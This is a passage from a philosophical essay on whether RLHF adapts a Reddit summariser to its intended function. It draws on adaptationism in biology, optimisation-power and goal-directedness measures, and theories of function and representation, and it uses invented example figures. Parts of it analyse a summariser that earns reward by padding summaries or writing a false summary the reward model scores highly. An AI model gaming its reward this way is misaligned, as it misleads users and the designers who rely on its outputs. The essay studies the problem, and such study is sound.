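A researcher might instead compare the summariser with all networks that have the same training loss. Training loss can't rank these networks or show which objective they are adapted to. Suppose that the first sentence of every training post states the main point. One network has learned to find the main point, while another has learned to shorten the first sentence, and they give the same probabilities on every training example. Both networks could then be described as adapted to either objective. Measuring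 the loss more precisely wouldn't help, because the two objectives call for the same outputs on all of these posts. Posts that make their main point at the end would distinguish the networks, but using them would change the environment and therefore the claim about adaptation.

The class of systems that developers could have trained with the same amount of computation is wider, including other network designs, other mixtures of data and other ways of splitting training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Nobody can list all of these, so in practice developers compare a system with the few alternatives that someone has trained. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, compared a small RLHF model with a larger supervised one, which are only two of the many possible systems.

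The widest class of alternatives contains anything someone could have built instead, including a program that copies out three key sentences. Biologists face the same problem when they decide which variants to count as possible. Orzack and Sober (1994), in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, argue that the fact that no elephants escape predators by flying has no bearing on whether an elephant's traits are the best available to elephants. They call a trait locally optimal if it is the best of the variants available to a particular population. Novick, in *One Kind of Adaptationism*, replies that selection may explain why a trait beat the available alternatives, but not why the trait exists rather than some variant that never appeared, perhaps because the organism's development could not produce that variant.

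Novick's point applies even more strongly to AI systems, because developers help to decide which alternatives are available. If a company collects only quick judgments from raters, it cannot train a summariser on careful ones. Its model may well be the best it could train from that data, but the company can still be criticised for not collecting better data.

### Which measure?

The following figures are invented. They compare an RLHF summariser with a second run of the same procedure, a model trained with the same amount of computation but only by supervised learning, and a system someone could have trained on summaries by professional editors. Training loss here means prediction error on the Reddit summaries from the supervised stage. Held-out loss is the same measure on Reddit summaries kept out of training, and it would be high for a network that had only memorised its examples.

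| Metric | RLHF summariser | New seed | Supervised only | Editors' summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss (lower is better) | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 2.9 |
| Held-out loss (lower is better) | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Reward-model score | 2.1 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Readers who answer a question correctly | 78% | 80% | 66% | 84% |
| The same, for the worst type of post | 55% | 41% | 50% | 70% |

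Compared with the new seed alone, the RLHF summariser has the same training loss and a lower held-out loss, but it informs readers slightly less well. It no longer has the lowest held-out loss when the supervised model is included, because reinforcement learning has moved it away from imitating Reddit users. It does best on the worst type of post unless the comparison includes the editors' system. The reward model's score is the only measure on which it beats all three alternatives. It is therefore adapted to that score whichever of these systems it is compared with, but it is adapted to informing readers only when compared with the supervised model alone.

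Worst-case performance is also harder to measure than it appears from the last row. A test finds the worst result among only the posts someone tried, so it can miss rare failures that training also never sampled.

### Optimisation power in bits

So far the only verdicts have been "best" and "not best". In *Measuring Optimization Power*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to express how exceptional a result is. One ranks all the possible outcomes, counts those at least as good as the outcome that actually occurred, and divides by the total. In the terms used here,

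bits = −log₂ (members of C that do at least as well as S / all members of C)

The summariser scores 10 bits if one in 1,024 random networks does at least as well, but only 1 bit when compared with networks trained from different seeds, half of which do at least as well. Both scores can be correct, because the 10 bits mainly reflect how far the training procedure improves on chance, and the 1 bit means that this network is an ordinary product of that procedure.

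This measure depends only on how the outcomes rank. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is worth −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, no matter how much better the best outcome is. Ties count as at least as good, so if all the networks in a class have the same training loss, each scores zero bits on training loss relative to that class.

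Counting works only for a finite class. Networks have continuous parameters, so we need a probability distribution to weight each region of parameter space. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that saying a one-in-a-million result takes "a million random tries" leaves it unclear what a random try is. The objection has some force here, because drawing the random parameters from a wider or narrower range would change the fraction of networks that do well, and nothing about the summariser determines which range is right.

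The fraction may also be too small to estimate. If 1,000 random networks all do worse than the summariser, a researcher can be 95% confident that the true fraction is below about 0.3%, which means at least 8.4 bits. The true number of bits for a language model must be far higher, since random networks essentially never write a readable summary, but the researcher could not find out how much higher by sampling. The 1 bit for seeds is much easier to check, though each extra run takes as much compute as the first.

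### Selection can stop short of the best

A system selected for an objective (adapted in the historical sense) is not necessarily the best available at it (adapted in the comparative sense). Biologists have argued for decades about the corresponding inference from selection to optimality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism*, adaptationists treat natural selection as the only important cause of a trait's evolution. Orzack and Sober separate this view from the weaker claims that selection played some role in a trait's evolution and that it was an important cause. The adaptationist claims that selection is a sufficient explanation of the trait and that the trait is locally optimal.

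The sickle-cell gene variant illustrates the difference. One copy gives some protection against malaria, and two copies cause a serious disease. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, those with one copy 1, and those with two copies 0.2. Selection then holds the variant at a frequency of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8), or about 11%. Although nothing except selection has affected the frequencies, only about 20% of people have the optimal combination, because parents with one copy each also have children with none or two.

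To test the adaptationist claim, Orzack and Sober would first calculate what a trait should be if selection were the only force acting on it, and compare that prediction with observation. They would then check whether the prediction fits all individuals equally well, because a population can match it on average while its members differ for reasons unrelated to selection.

They found hundreds of published tests of such models but only two sets of studies that included both steps. In one, female digger wasps either dug a nest or entered a nest that another female might be using. The model predicted the mix of the two behaviours in New Hampshire, and individual wasps did not differ significantly in their mix, so Orzack and Sober accept that the behaviour of these wasps was optimal. The same model failed for wasps in Michigan. The other set measured the ratio of sons to daughters in 12 strains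 of the parasitic wasp *Nasonia vitripennis*. Most strains followed the predicted trend, but their ratios did not match the predicted values and the strains differed from one another. Orzack and Sober conclude that selection had been important in *Nasonia* but had not produced the optimum.

RLHF would allow a similar test, at least in a simple case. In the earlier example with three outputs and β = 1, the optimum under the KL penalty was about (0.43, 0.10, 0.47). If ten training runs each came close to these numbers, we could reasonably say that training reaches its optimum. If the third output's probability averaged 0.47 but ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 across runs, the reward would clearly matter, but something else would determine where each run ended.

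### Does selection maximise fitness?

Biologists disagree more broadly about whether selection tends to increase fitness at all. Ecologists often assume that organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness, while most population geneticists doubt that any general principle justifies this. Birch, in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, largely sides with the geneticists. He points out that the claim that selection maximises fitness could be about the average fitness of a population or the fitness of each individual, and that it could describe the state at which evolution stops or only the direction of change under selection.

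Selection alone can lower a population's average fitness. In a hypothetical population of sharers and cheats, where x is the fraction of sharers, a sharer has fitness 1 + 2x and a cheat has fitness 2 + 2x. Cheats always do better, so they spread. Average fitness is 2 + x, which falls from 3 when everyone shares to 2 when nobody does. The average is then at its minimum, even though each cheat is doing as well as it can given what the others do, since a lone sharer would have a fitness of only 1.

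Selection can lower average fitness, although R. A. Fisher's "fundamental theorem" of 1930 seems to rule this out. The theorem equates the rate of increase in fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness (roughly, the part of the variation that comes from genes acting independently), and a variance can't be negative. But on the modern interpretation, the theorem covers only the change that would occur if each type's fitness stayed the same. Suppose half the population are sharers, with a fitness of 2, and half are cheats, with a fitness of 3, so the average is 2.5. The share of sharers then falls to 0.5 × 2/2.5 = 0.4. If fitnesses had stayed the same, the average would now be 2.6. That rise of 0.1 equals the variance of 0.25 divided by the old average of 2.5, as the theorem requires. But with fewer sharers, the fitnesses have dropped to 1.8 and 2.8, so the average is actually 2.4.

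Some theorists, including Steven Frank and Alan Grafen, treat the rise of 0.1 as the part of the change that natural selection causes. Birch objects that selection often changes fitnesses too, by changing how common each type is. The example supports him, since nothing except selection has happened to these animals.

Grafen has also tried to justify the ecologists' assumption more directly. His Formal Darwinism project links the Price equation to the mathematics of choosing the best option, so that biologists could treat an organism as an agent maximising its fitness. Birch argues that these links do not establish a biologically significant maximisation principle. He recommends looking for conditions under which selection does maximise something, then showing that a particular trait evolved under them.

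One candidate is Peter Hammerstein's "streetcar theory". It says that a population makes temporary stops, which depend on its genetics, until new mutations let it move on. Eventually it reaches a point where each individual does as well as it can given what the others are doing. Birch notes that this happens only if the environment stays the same for long enough and the genes are flexible enough to overcome the obstacles.

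Reinforcement learning with fixed rewards meets a condition of the kind Birch recommends. Under the replicator equation, the average reward cannot fall in this case, because its rate of increase is a variance, which is never negative. If the rewards depend on what other systems do, as when two systems train by playing against each other, the average reward is no longer guaranteed not to fall, for the same reason as with the sharers and cheats.

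### Why training stops where it does

Developers also often choose to stop training before it reaches the lowest possible training loss. In early stopping, they halt when held-out loss stops improving, even though training loss is still falling. The resulting network may have the lowest held-out loss of the saved checkpoints.

The KL penalty works differently because it changes which policy counts as best. A policy that gives the three outputs with probabilities 0.43, 0.10 and 0.47 gets an average reward of about 1.4, while one that always gives the third output would get 2. The first policy is optimal for reward minus the penalty but far from optimal for reward alone. Anyone who calls it "adapted to the reward model's score" needs to say whether they have included the penalty.

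Gradient descent can also settle in a local optimum, where no small change reduces the loss although a better point exists elsewhere. For example, if the loss for a single parameter θ is (θ² − 1)² + 0.3θ + 1, small steps from θ = 1 end near 0.96, where the loss is about 1.29. The loss is only about 0.69 near θ = −1.04, but the parameter would have to pass through higher losses to get there. The network at 0.96 is adapted compared with nearby values of θ, but not compared with all values. Orzack and Sober use "locally optimal" differently, to mean the best of everything open to a population, however different the alternatives are from one another.

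### Measuring goal-directedness against a baseline

A formal measure of goal-directedness, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), also relies on a comparison with chance. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) propose it in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, starting from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps to predict its behaviour. To apply MEG, one chooses a utility function, which gives each outcome a value, and finds the most random policy for each level of average utility that a policy could achieve. MEG measures how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actual behaviour than a policy that chooses uniformly at random does.

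In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves towards it 80% of the time. The best-predicting policy also moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50

The uniform policy gives each direction a probability of 0.5, for an average of ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, or 1 bit with base-2 logarithms. Yudkowsky's measure also gives 1 bit, since half of all random moves would reach the cheese.

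A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also has a MEG of 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its movements perfectly, but it would be the worst in its class on a metric of cheese obtained. MEG therefore measures how well a goal explains behaviour, not how well the behaviour serves the goal, though MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score.

MEG also depends on how hard the goal is. When the team enlarged the goal in a small grid world from one square to four, optimal policies scored lower for reaching it, because more of the alternatives also did well. But the policies still headed for the nearest goal squares, so they kept high scores for a narrower goal of just those squares. The choice of variables can also make the measure trivial. Any policy that always responds the same way to a given input has the maximum MEG with respect to its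 own actions, so the team say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that problems of this kind make it impossible to measure goal-directedness objectively. They ask whether a mouse that runs to cheese wants this piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it moves, so that random behaviour is as good as any other. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system it is supposed to represent.

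This seems partly right, but it doesn't make the scores arbitrary. Once someone has fixed the goal, the baseline and the environment, whether the mouse beats the baseline is a matter of fact. The question about the cheese is harder, because it asks which goal to name when several predict the same behaviour. This is the same problem as the tie between finding the main point and shortening the first sentence, and it also needs a test in which the candidate goals predict different behaviour.

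A random baseline has another weakness, which is that a system may fall short of the optimum because it lacks the ability rather than the inclination. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare each model with the best that a policy of equal capability could do:

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score at this capability − random score)

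In one of the study's tasks, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring the blocks with a noisy instrument, with no limit on the number of measurements. The study first tested how accurately the model could estimate heights when that was its only task, and then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always estimated heights that accurately. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers 16.4 cm and the simulated ones 17 cm. The model's goal-directedness is its gain over random towers divided by the simulated gain, or 1.4/2 = 0.7. If perfect measurement would give 17.8 cm, comparing the model with that optimum instead would give only 1.4/2.8 = 0.5. The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and most did not make full use of their abilities, often because they measured the blocks too few times. Prompts meant to motivate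 them helped only somewhat.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared the moves of a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, with optimal paths through grid mazes. The model chose the best move less often as the mazes grew larger and gained more walls, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. In one maze, the team placed a key that opened nothing. The model still reached the goal in 98.9% of its attempts, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. The success rate alone would not have revealed this behaviour.

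Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks, called probes, to read the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the maze, including approximate positions for the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some moves that are mistakes in the real maze may be the best available in the maze as the model represents it.

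## Does training give a system the function its designers intended?

A comparison can show that one summariser informs readers better than another, but not that either is defective, since the worst of five excellent summarisers still does its job. Calling a false summary a malfunction requires a standard that the summariser ought to meet, which a function would supply.

The summariser might get its function from its training, as hearts got theirs from natural selection, or from people's intentions, as windscreen wipers do. If the function comes from training, it may not be the one the designers intended. If it comes from people's intentions, RLHF only changed how well the summariser performs it.

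### How learning could create functions

Like Garson, Godfrey-Smith supports the selected-effects theory and has suggested that learning can create functions. According to *Biological functions are causes, not effects* (García-Valdecasas and Deacon, 2023), he suggested this in 1994 for behaviours learned by trial and error. Garson also applies the theory to the immune system, which produces a huge variety of antibodies at random, removes those that attack the body's own tissue and multiplies those that bind to an invader.

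The philosopher Nicholas Shea gives learning an even more independent role. As Butlin (2022) explains in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Shea treats natural selection and learning from feedback as two separate processes that can stabilise a feature, making it persist in a population or a system because of its effects. The feature then has the function of producing those effects.

Shea holds that learning can give a system functions because, like natural selection, it builds complex systems that can bring about an outcome reliably in varied circumstances. He does not think that persisting because of an effect is enough. A leak in a gas hose might remain because it poisons anyone who comes to repair it, but poisoning people is not its function, since the leak is not a complex system of this kind. Butlin adds that every real learning process either evolved or had a designer, so the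 process itself has a function. He thinks this makes it more reasonable to say that its products can succeed or fail.

Shea's view, unlike Garson's, does not require the circuits in a network to form a population of competitors, so even supervised gradient descent, which is not in general a kind of selection, could create functions. Butlin accepts this because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies those that have the wrong ones.

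The summariser could therefore have acquired functions at every stage of its training. Suppose it contains a circuit that copies names from the post into the summary. Supervised fine-tuning may have stabilised this circuit because the circuit helped predict what Reddit users had written. The circuit could then have gained another function during reinforcement learning if copying the right name raised the reward model's score.

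The designers' intentions also matter, but only indirectly. The designers set up the training procedure to produce good summarisers. If their reward model overvalues length, training may stabilise a circuit that pads summaries. That circuit then does exactly what training stabilised it to do, but the training procedure has failed because it produced the wrong kind of summariser.

García-Valdecasas and Deacon object to basing functions on history at all. William Harvey identified the heart's function two centuries before Darwin, so he can't have done it by studying natural selection. A useful new mutation also has no selected-effects function. Similar objections apply to AI. Researchers usually work out what a circuit does by examining the finished network rather than its training record. And if someone starts using the Reddit summariser on legal contracts, its training gives it no function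 in that work.

Harvey's case is not decisive, because the evidence that something has a function can differ from what gives it that function. Harvey could see that hearts pump and that animals die when their hearts stop, and these facts are good evidence of what selection favoured. The legal contracts case is harder to answer. A defender of the historical view can call summarising contracts a lucky use of the system, like using a nose to hold up spectacles, but a law firm that bought the system for this purpose would still say it had failed if it got a contract wrong.

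### From functions to goals

Something can have a function without having a goal. The heart can pump well or badly, but it doesn't pursue anything. Butlin therefore asks what else a system needs for its outputs to count as attempts to achieve something.

He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird's visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at a few pellets, finds them tasty and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. For Dretske, the pecking is an action because the state's correlation with red pellets is part of why the bird learned to peck in response to it.

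AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, seems to meet the same conditions. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training strengthened the connection between that pattern and the label "panda" because of that correlation. But Butlin finds it unnatural to call AlexNet an agent, so he thinks Dretske's account leaves something out.

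His contrasting example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen's pixels and the score. In training, AlexNet received the correct label for each picture, and its answers did not affect which picture came next. DQN's only feedback on its moves was the change in score, and each move affected what appeared on the screen next.

DQN had to learn the value of moves that pay off only later. It kept an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, and after each move it adjusted this estimate in the direction of

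R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a number that gives later rewards less weight.

Suppose a player can pick up a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or climb a ladder, which scores nothing but leads to treasure worth 10. All the estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment covers half the difference. The first time the player climbs the ladder, the ladder's estimate stays at zero, but the estimate for taking the treasure rises to 5. The next time, the difference for the ladder is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. The coin's estimate can never exceed 1, so the system now ranks the ladder above the coin.

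Butlin calls a move like climbing the ladder instrumental, because the system makes it for the sake of what it leads to. His argument runs as follows:

1. Learning from feedback, like natural selection, can give a feature of a system a function, and so a standard by which the feature succeeds or fails.
2. A goal is a standard for the whole system, which applies to what it does over a series of interactions with its environment.
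3. Outputs are subject to such a standard only if they result from learning or reasoning that responds to instrumental value.
4. Reinforcement learning of DQN's kind responds to instrumental value, and AlexNet's supervised learning does not.
5. DQN therefore has goals and is an agent, while AlexNet has features with functions but no goals.

The third step is the most doubtful. It implies that a network trained to copy DQN's moves by supervised learning would not be an agent, even if it played identically. Butlin accepts this, because the copy never learned from the consequences of its moves. He also thinks that DQN remains an agent after its developers stop training it, because its training history still explains its moves. This view is reasonable for explaining why a system produces its outputs and for deciding what standard to judge them by. It is much less helpful for predicting behaviour,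 because DQN and a perfect copy would do the same thing in every game.

### Do language models have goals in this sense?

Butlin concluded in 2022 that language models with only pretraining are not agents. During pretraining, the next word comes from an existing text whatever the model predicted, so the model can't learn to choose a word for what it makes possible later. Each word the finished model writes becomes part of its next input, but the model didn't learn under those conditions. Butlin wrote that a language model could choose words instrumentally only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences of outputs.

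It isn't obvious whether RLHF met these conditions for the Reddit summariser. The summariser wrote one token at a time, each token became part of the input for the next, and the reward model scored the complete summary. An opening phrase could therefore become more common because it led to good endings. Butlin counts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, even though it only records how much reward followed each action. RLHF gives credit to early tokens in a similar way.

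However, one could treat the whole summary as a single output. The summary has no effect on which post comes next, so the task then resembles a bandit problem, in which a system learns which of several options gives the most reward but its choices never change its situation. Butlin says that systems for solving bandit problems are generally not agents. He takes a similar view of translation programs that compare several candidate sentences before choosing one, because they output whole sentences and don't choose them for their effects on later inputs.

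Reinforcement learning on longer tasks removes most of this uncertainty. For example, developers now train language models to repair software by letting them run commands, read the results and try again. They reward the model if the program passes its tests at the end. Opening a file earns no reward by itself, but it may reveal the fault. The model's next input also includes error messages and other text that it did not write. This training meets both of Butlin's conditions, so a language model that has learned this way has goals in his sense.

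Butlin uses "goal" in a limited sense. He says his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal to act in a goal-directed way rather than from habit. The goal he attributes to such a system is greater reward over the episode, even if its designers intended something else, such as well-written, maintainable software.

### Can RLHF create functions that concern the world?

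The Reddit summariser's designers wanted summaries that were true to the posts, not just high scores. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that RLHF can give a model's internal states functions that depend on how things are outside the model. They mainly ask whether those states can be about anything beyond text, or whether only human readers give them meaning.

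According to some theories of how brain states represent things, a state must carry information about what it represents, as smoke carries information about fire, and selection or learning must have given it the function of carrying that information. Without a function, the state could not be mistaken. For example, some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. These neurons also respond to the Kanizsa triangle, an illusion in which people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there. This response is an error because the neurons' function is to detect edges. If they had no function, the illusion would just be another thing they respond to.

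Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models easily meet the first condition, although their information comes through human writers. Most people know of enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but they can still think and talk about it.

It is harder to show that a model's states have the function of carrying such information. In pretraining, the model's immediate task is to predict tokens, and success at that task depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore look for "ultimate" functions, which the model fulfils by predicting tokens but which depend on facts outside the text.

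Their main argument concerns fine-tuning on human preferences. They imagine a model trained by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable without a separate reward model. The judges choose between answers solely for factual accuracy. Training then favours internal states that help the model answer accurately, so those states acquire the function of keeping track of the relevant facts. When the model makes a mistake, the states fail to perform their function, as the edge-detecting neurons do.

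One objection is that fine-tuning is a small part of training and adds little to what models can do, so it seems odd for it to make the difference between having meaning and lacking it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that capability and meaning are separate matters, since very simple organisms have meaningful internal states. In their view, fine-tuning contributes a new standard of correctness.

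The argument seems to fit the Reddit summariser better than a general chatbot. The facts that matter are mostly in the post, which the summariser receives directly and the raters can read. The reward model also nearly always gave a lower score to a summary that attributed an action to the wrong person. A circuit that tracked who did what would therefore have helped the summariser earn reward, and this tracking could have become the circuit's function.

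But such a circuit would probably have existed before RLHF, and surviving RLHF would not by itself give it a function. The KL penalty discourages changes to the model's outputs, and parts that the reward barely affects may survive because nothing in training selects against them. One would have to show that the circuit survived or grew stronger because accurate attributions earned higher scores.

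### Could pretraining be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that pretraining alone can sometimes create functions that concern the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, so a model may predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorising sentences.

Coelho Mollo and Millière's best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. It was given neither the rules nor the board, but researchers found that its internal activity represented each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" for the player whose turn it was. When they changed this activity so that one of the opponent's squares read as the player's own, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network therefore used its representation of the board to make predictions. Coelho Mollo and Millière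 conclude that these patterns of activity have the function of tracking the board.

They admit that games are a special case, because Othello has fixed rules and a definite set of legal moves, while most text is not governed by anything so well defined. They expect pretraining to create such functions only in limited areas. If storytelling is one of them, the Reddit summariser may already have had states for tracking who did what before it was trained on human preferences. The function of these states would be to represent the people in a story correctly, which helps in producing accurate summaries but is a different function from producing them.

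Coelho Mollo and Millière use two thought experiments to illustrate how much depends on a network's history. In the first, a network's random starting parameters happen to match those of a fully trained model exactly. They say that its states represent nothing, because no learning process has given them functions. In the second, a network goes through pretraining only, but by coincidence ends up with the same parameters as a model that has also had preference tuning. Its states have whatever functions pretraining gave them, but none of those that the other model got from human preferences. The same false statement could therefore be a malfunction in only one of the two networks.

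### Truth or the raters' beliefs?

Unlike the imaginary judges, who choose the more accurate answer, real judges can only choose the one that seems more accurate to them. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), uses the same kind of theory to reach a different conclusion. It argues that after pretraining, a language model's internal states represent co-occurrence statistics (which words tend to appear together), and that fine-tuning redirects these states towards human beliefs, which reach the model through text and through the labels people give its outputs.

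Suppose raters compare a true answer with a false one for each of 100 questions and choose the one they believe. They choose the true answer 90 times and the false one 10 times. Training then makes all 100 chosen answers more probable, including the 10 false ones. Agreement with the raters' beliefs explains all 100 choices, while truth explains only 90.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, contrasts language models with the animals for which philosophers developed these theories. A frog that snaps at shadows instead of flies goes hungry, whatever anyone believes about flies. A language model has no such contact with the world, and in Cojocariu's view its connection to the world comes from the human raters.

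The raters presumably believed most of the 90 true answers because they had good evidence for them, so the truth of an answer still helped to cause the reward. It did so through the raters' beliefs, but that isn't a problem in itself. Pumping blood also helps an animal to leave offspring only indirectly, for example by supplying its muscles with oxygen, and we still call pumping the heart's function.

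The 10 errors are harder to explain away, especially if they have something in common. If all 10 come from a subject about which the raters share a misconception, training has consistently favoured that misconception, and it would be strange to say that the model's states have the function of tracking the truth on that subject. Coelho Mollo and Millière partly allow for this by limiting their claim to areas in which preference tuning has emphasised accuracy. For the Reddit summariser, the relevant beliefs are about what a post says, which raters can check by rereading it. Mistakes are probably rare when raters read carefully, but may not be when they skim.

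The ICML paper also argues that a system can be competent at tasks about the world without having states directed at the world, at least in the case of understanding. A summariser whose states represented only raters' beliefs about posts could still produce accurate summaries, as long as those beliefs were mostly true. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant gives developers a similar role to the raters, arguing that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their developers construct, rather than representing the world directly.

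Training that doesn't depend on raters weakens this challenge. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on what people believe about it. In a blog post looking back on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of models that control robots, which learn from images, language and records of movements. Training stabilises some of these models' internal states because those states help to choose actions that have the right results in the world. They also point out a difficulty with systems that combine a language model with memory, tools and the ability to run code. It isn't clear whether the states of such a system belong to the model, to one of the added parts or to the whole system, and each part may have a different history.

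### Functions from intention

People who buy a summariser want accurate summaries, and they judge it by whether it provides them. They don't usually ask how its circuits became stabilised. This suggests that AI systems get their functions from intentions, as other artefacts do.

Designers' intentions can plausibly give a whole system a function, but it is harder to see how they could give functions to its parts. The designer of a car knows what a wiper blade is for, whereas nobody decided what a particular circuit in a neural network should do. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, reports that Hurshman argued in 2024 that the components of opaque neural networks have no functions derived from intention, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how the components work.

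The abstract responds with an account of "deployment functions". A whole system has the deployment function of doing X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A component has the function of doing F if doing F is how it contributes to what the whole system is for, even if nobody knows that the component exists.

The abstract's main example is Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would last in seawater, and theirs was unusually durable because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans didn't know this, so they could not have intended the minerals to form these structures. But they did intend the concrete to last, and the structures help it last. According to the abstract, forming them is therefore the minerals' function.

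The example answers Hurshman's argument well, at least if the argument assumes that each component's function needs its own intention. On this account, the summariser's function is to summarise accurately, even if RLHF rewarded something else. A circuit that tracks who did what has that tracking as its function if that is how it helps make summaries accurate, whichever stage of training produced it. The random network that happens to match a trained one would also acquire deployment functions as soon as someone put it to use.

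According to the abstract, this is closer to what researchers want to know when they study the inside of a network. They want to predict and prevent failures in the work people now use it for, and the standards of that work may differ from those of its training. This is persuasive for a company deciding whether its summariser is good enough. It is less persuasive for explaining why the summariser has a circuit that pads its summaries. The circuit might contribute nothing to accuracy and so have no deployment function, and researchers would have to look at the training to find out why it is there.

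Intentions also conflict more often than training histories do. The designers may want accurate summaries, the company that deploys the system may want summaries that keep people reading, and a user may want to make a post sound scandalous. Since the intentions of designers, deployers and users all count, the system seems to have three functions, and a lurid, false summary could fulfil the company's and the user's but not the designers'.

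Another difficulty is that a trained system may fail at its function without any of its circuits malfunctioning. Suppose the designers hope that their summariser will check its claims against the post, but none of its circuits does this. No circuit then has the function of checking, because none makes the sort of contribution that would give it that function. If the designers had added a separate checking program that never worked, they could say that the program was broken, but they can't point to any such part in a trained network.

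Some philosophers would prefer one theory of function for both organisms and artefacts. Capraru (2024), in *Teleological functional explanations*, keeps the historical account but adds a condition about contributing to a goal, and argues that this covers functions that come from evolution as well as from human intention. With this condition, a circuit that once earned reward by padding summaries might not have padding as its function, if padding serves no relevant goal. We would still have to decide whether the relevant goal is the designers' or, if Butlin is right, the system's own.

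### Functions without a standard

Many scientists use "function" without referring to history or to anyone's intentions. In 1975 the philosopher Robert Cummins proposed that a part's function is what it contributes to whichever capacity of the larger system we want to explain. In an account of how blood circulates, the heart's function is to pump. Its thumping can also have a function, in an account of how a doctor can diagnose heart disease with a stethoscope.

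These causal-role functions suit much of the research on how neural networks work. A researcher who wants to explain how the summariser gets names right can switch off one circuit after another to see which matter, without needing a theory of why those circuits exist.

However, a causal-role function sets no standard of failure. Suppose one circuit usually copies the right name into the summary but sometimes copies the wrong one. It contributes both to the summariser's capacity to get names right and to its capacity to get them wrong. Cummins's account lets a researcher analyse either capacity without treating one as the proper one. If the circuit began to copy only wrong names, its causal role would change, but on this account it would not be defective. To call it defective, the researcher would need some further reason to say that the system ought to get names right, such as its history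 or someone's intentions.

### A false summary that scores well

Suppose a man writes on Reddit that his sister borrowed his car and lent it to a friend, who crashed it. He asks whether he should make his sister pay. The summariser writes, "My sister crashed my car and I want to make her pay for it." The reward model gives this a score of 2.4, and it gives only 1.9 to a longer, accurate summary that mentions the friend. (The post and both scores are invented.)

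| Source of the standard | What it requires | Verdict on the false summary |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in training, for the whole system | A high score | Success |
| Reward in training, for a circuit that tracks who did what | A correct account of who crashed the car | Malfunction |
| The raters' beliefs | What raters would take the post to say | Success only if they would miss the mistake |
| The designers' intention | A summary that is true to the post | Malfunction |
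| Causal roles | Nothing | Neither |

The first two verdicts come from the same training history, and both can be correct because one concerns the whole system and the other concerns a part of it. If training kept the tracking circuit because accurate attributions generally raised scores, then the circuit has failed here, even though its failure did no harm. Similarly, a heart that stops while the patient is on a heart-lung machine has stopped doing what hearts are for, although the patient is safe. Another circuit may have made the summary sound confident, and if training stabilised that circuit because confident summaries scored well, it worked properly.

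A rater who skimmed the post might also think that the sister crashed the car, and the summary would then match the belief that training favoured. A rater who read carefully would reject the summary, in which case only the reward model made a mistake. The score is 2.4 either way, so it can't show which happened.

The designers and most users would call the summary a failure in any case. But a user who wanted to make the sister look bad might be delighted with it, and if using a system for a purpose is enough to give it a function, that user's standard counts too.

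### What would make the claim true?

A developer who says that RLHF has adapted a summariser to its intended function could mean several things, each of which needs different evidence.

If the function comes from training history, accurate summaries must have earned higher scores because they were accurate, and those scores must have created or maintained the features that make the summariser accurate now. A developer could test this by repeating RLHF from the same starting model with raters who can't see the posts. These raters could still reward length, style and confidence, but they couldn't check accuracy. If the circuit for tracking who did what were just as strong after this training as after the original, there would be little reason to think the original raters' concern for accuracy had maintained it. If the circuit were much weaker, the developer would have some evidence for the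 claim.

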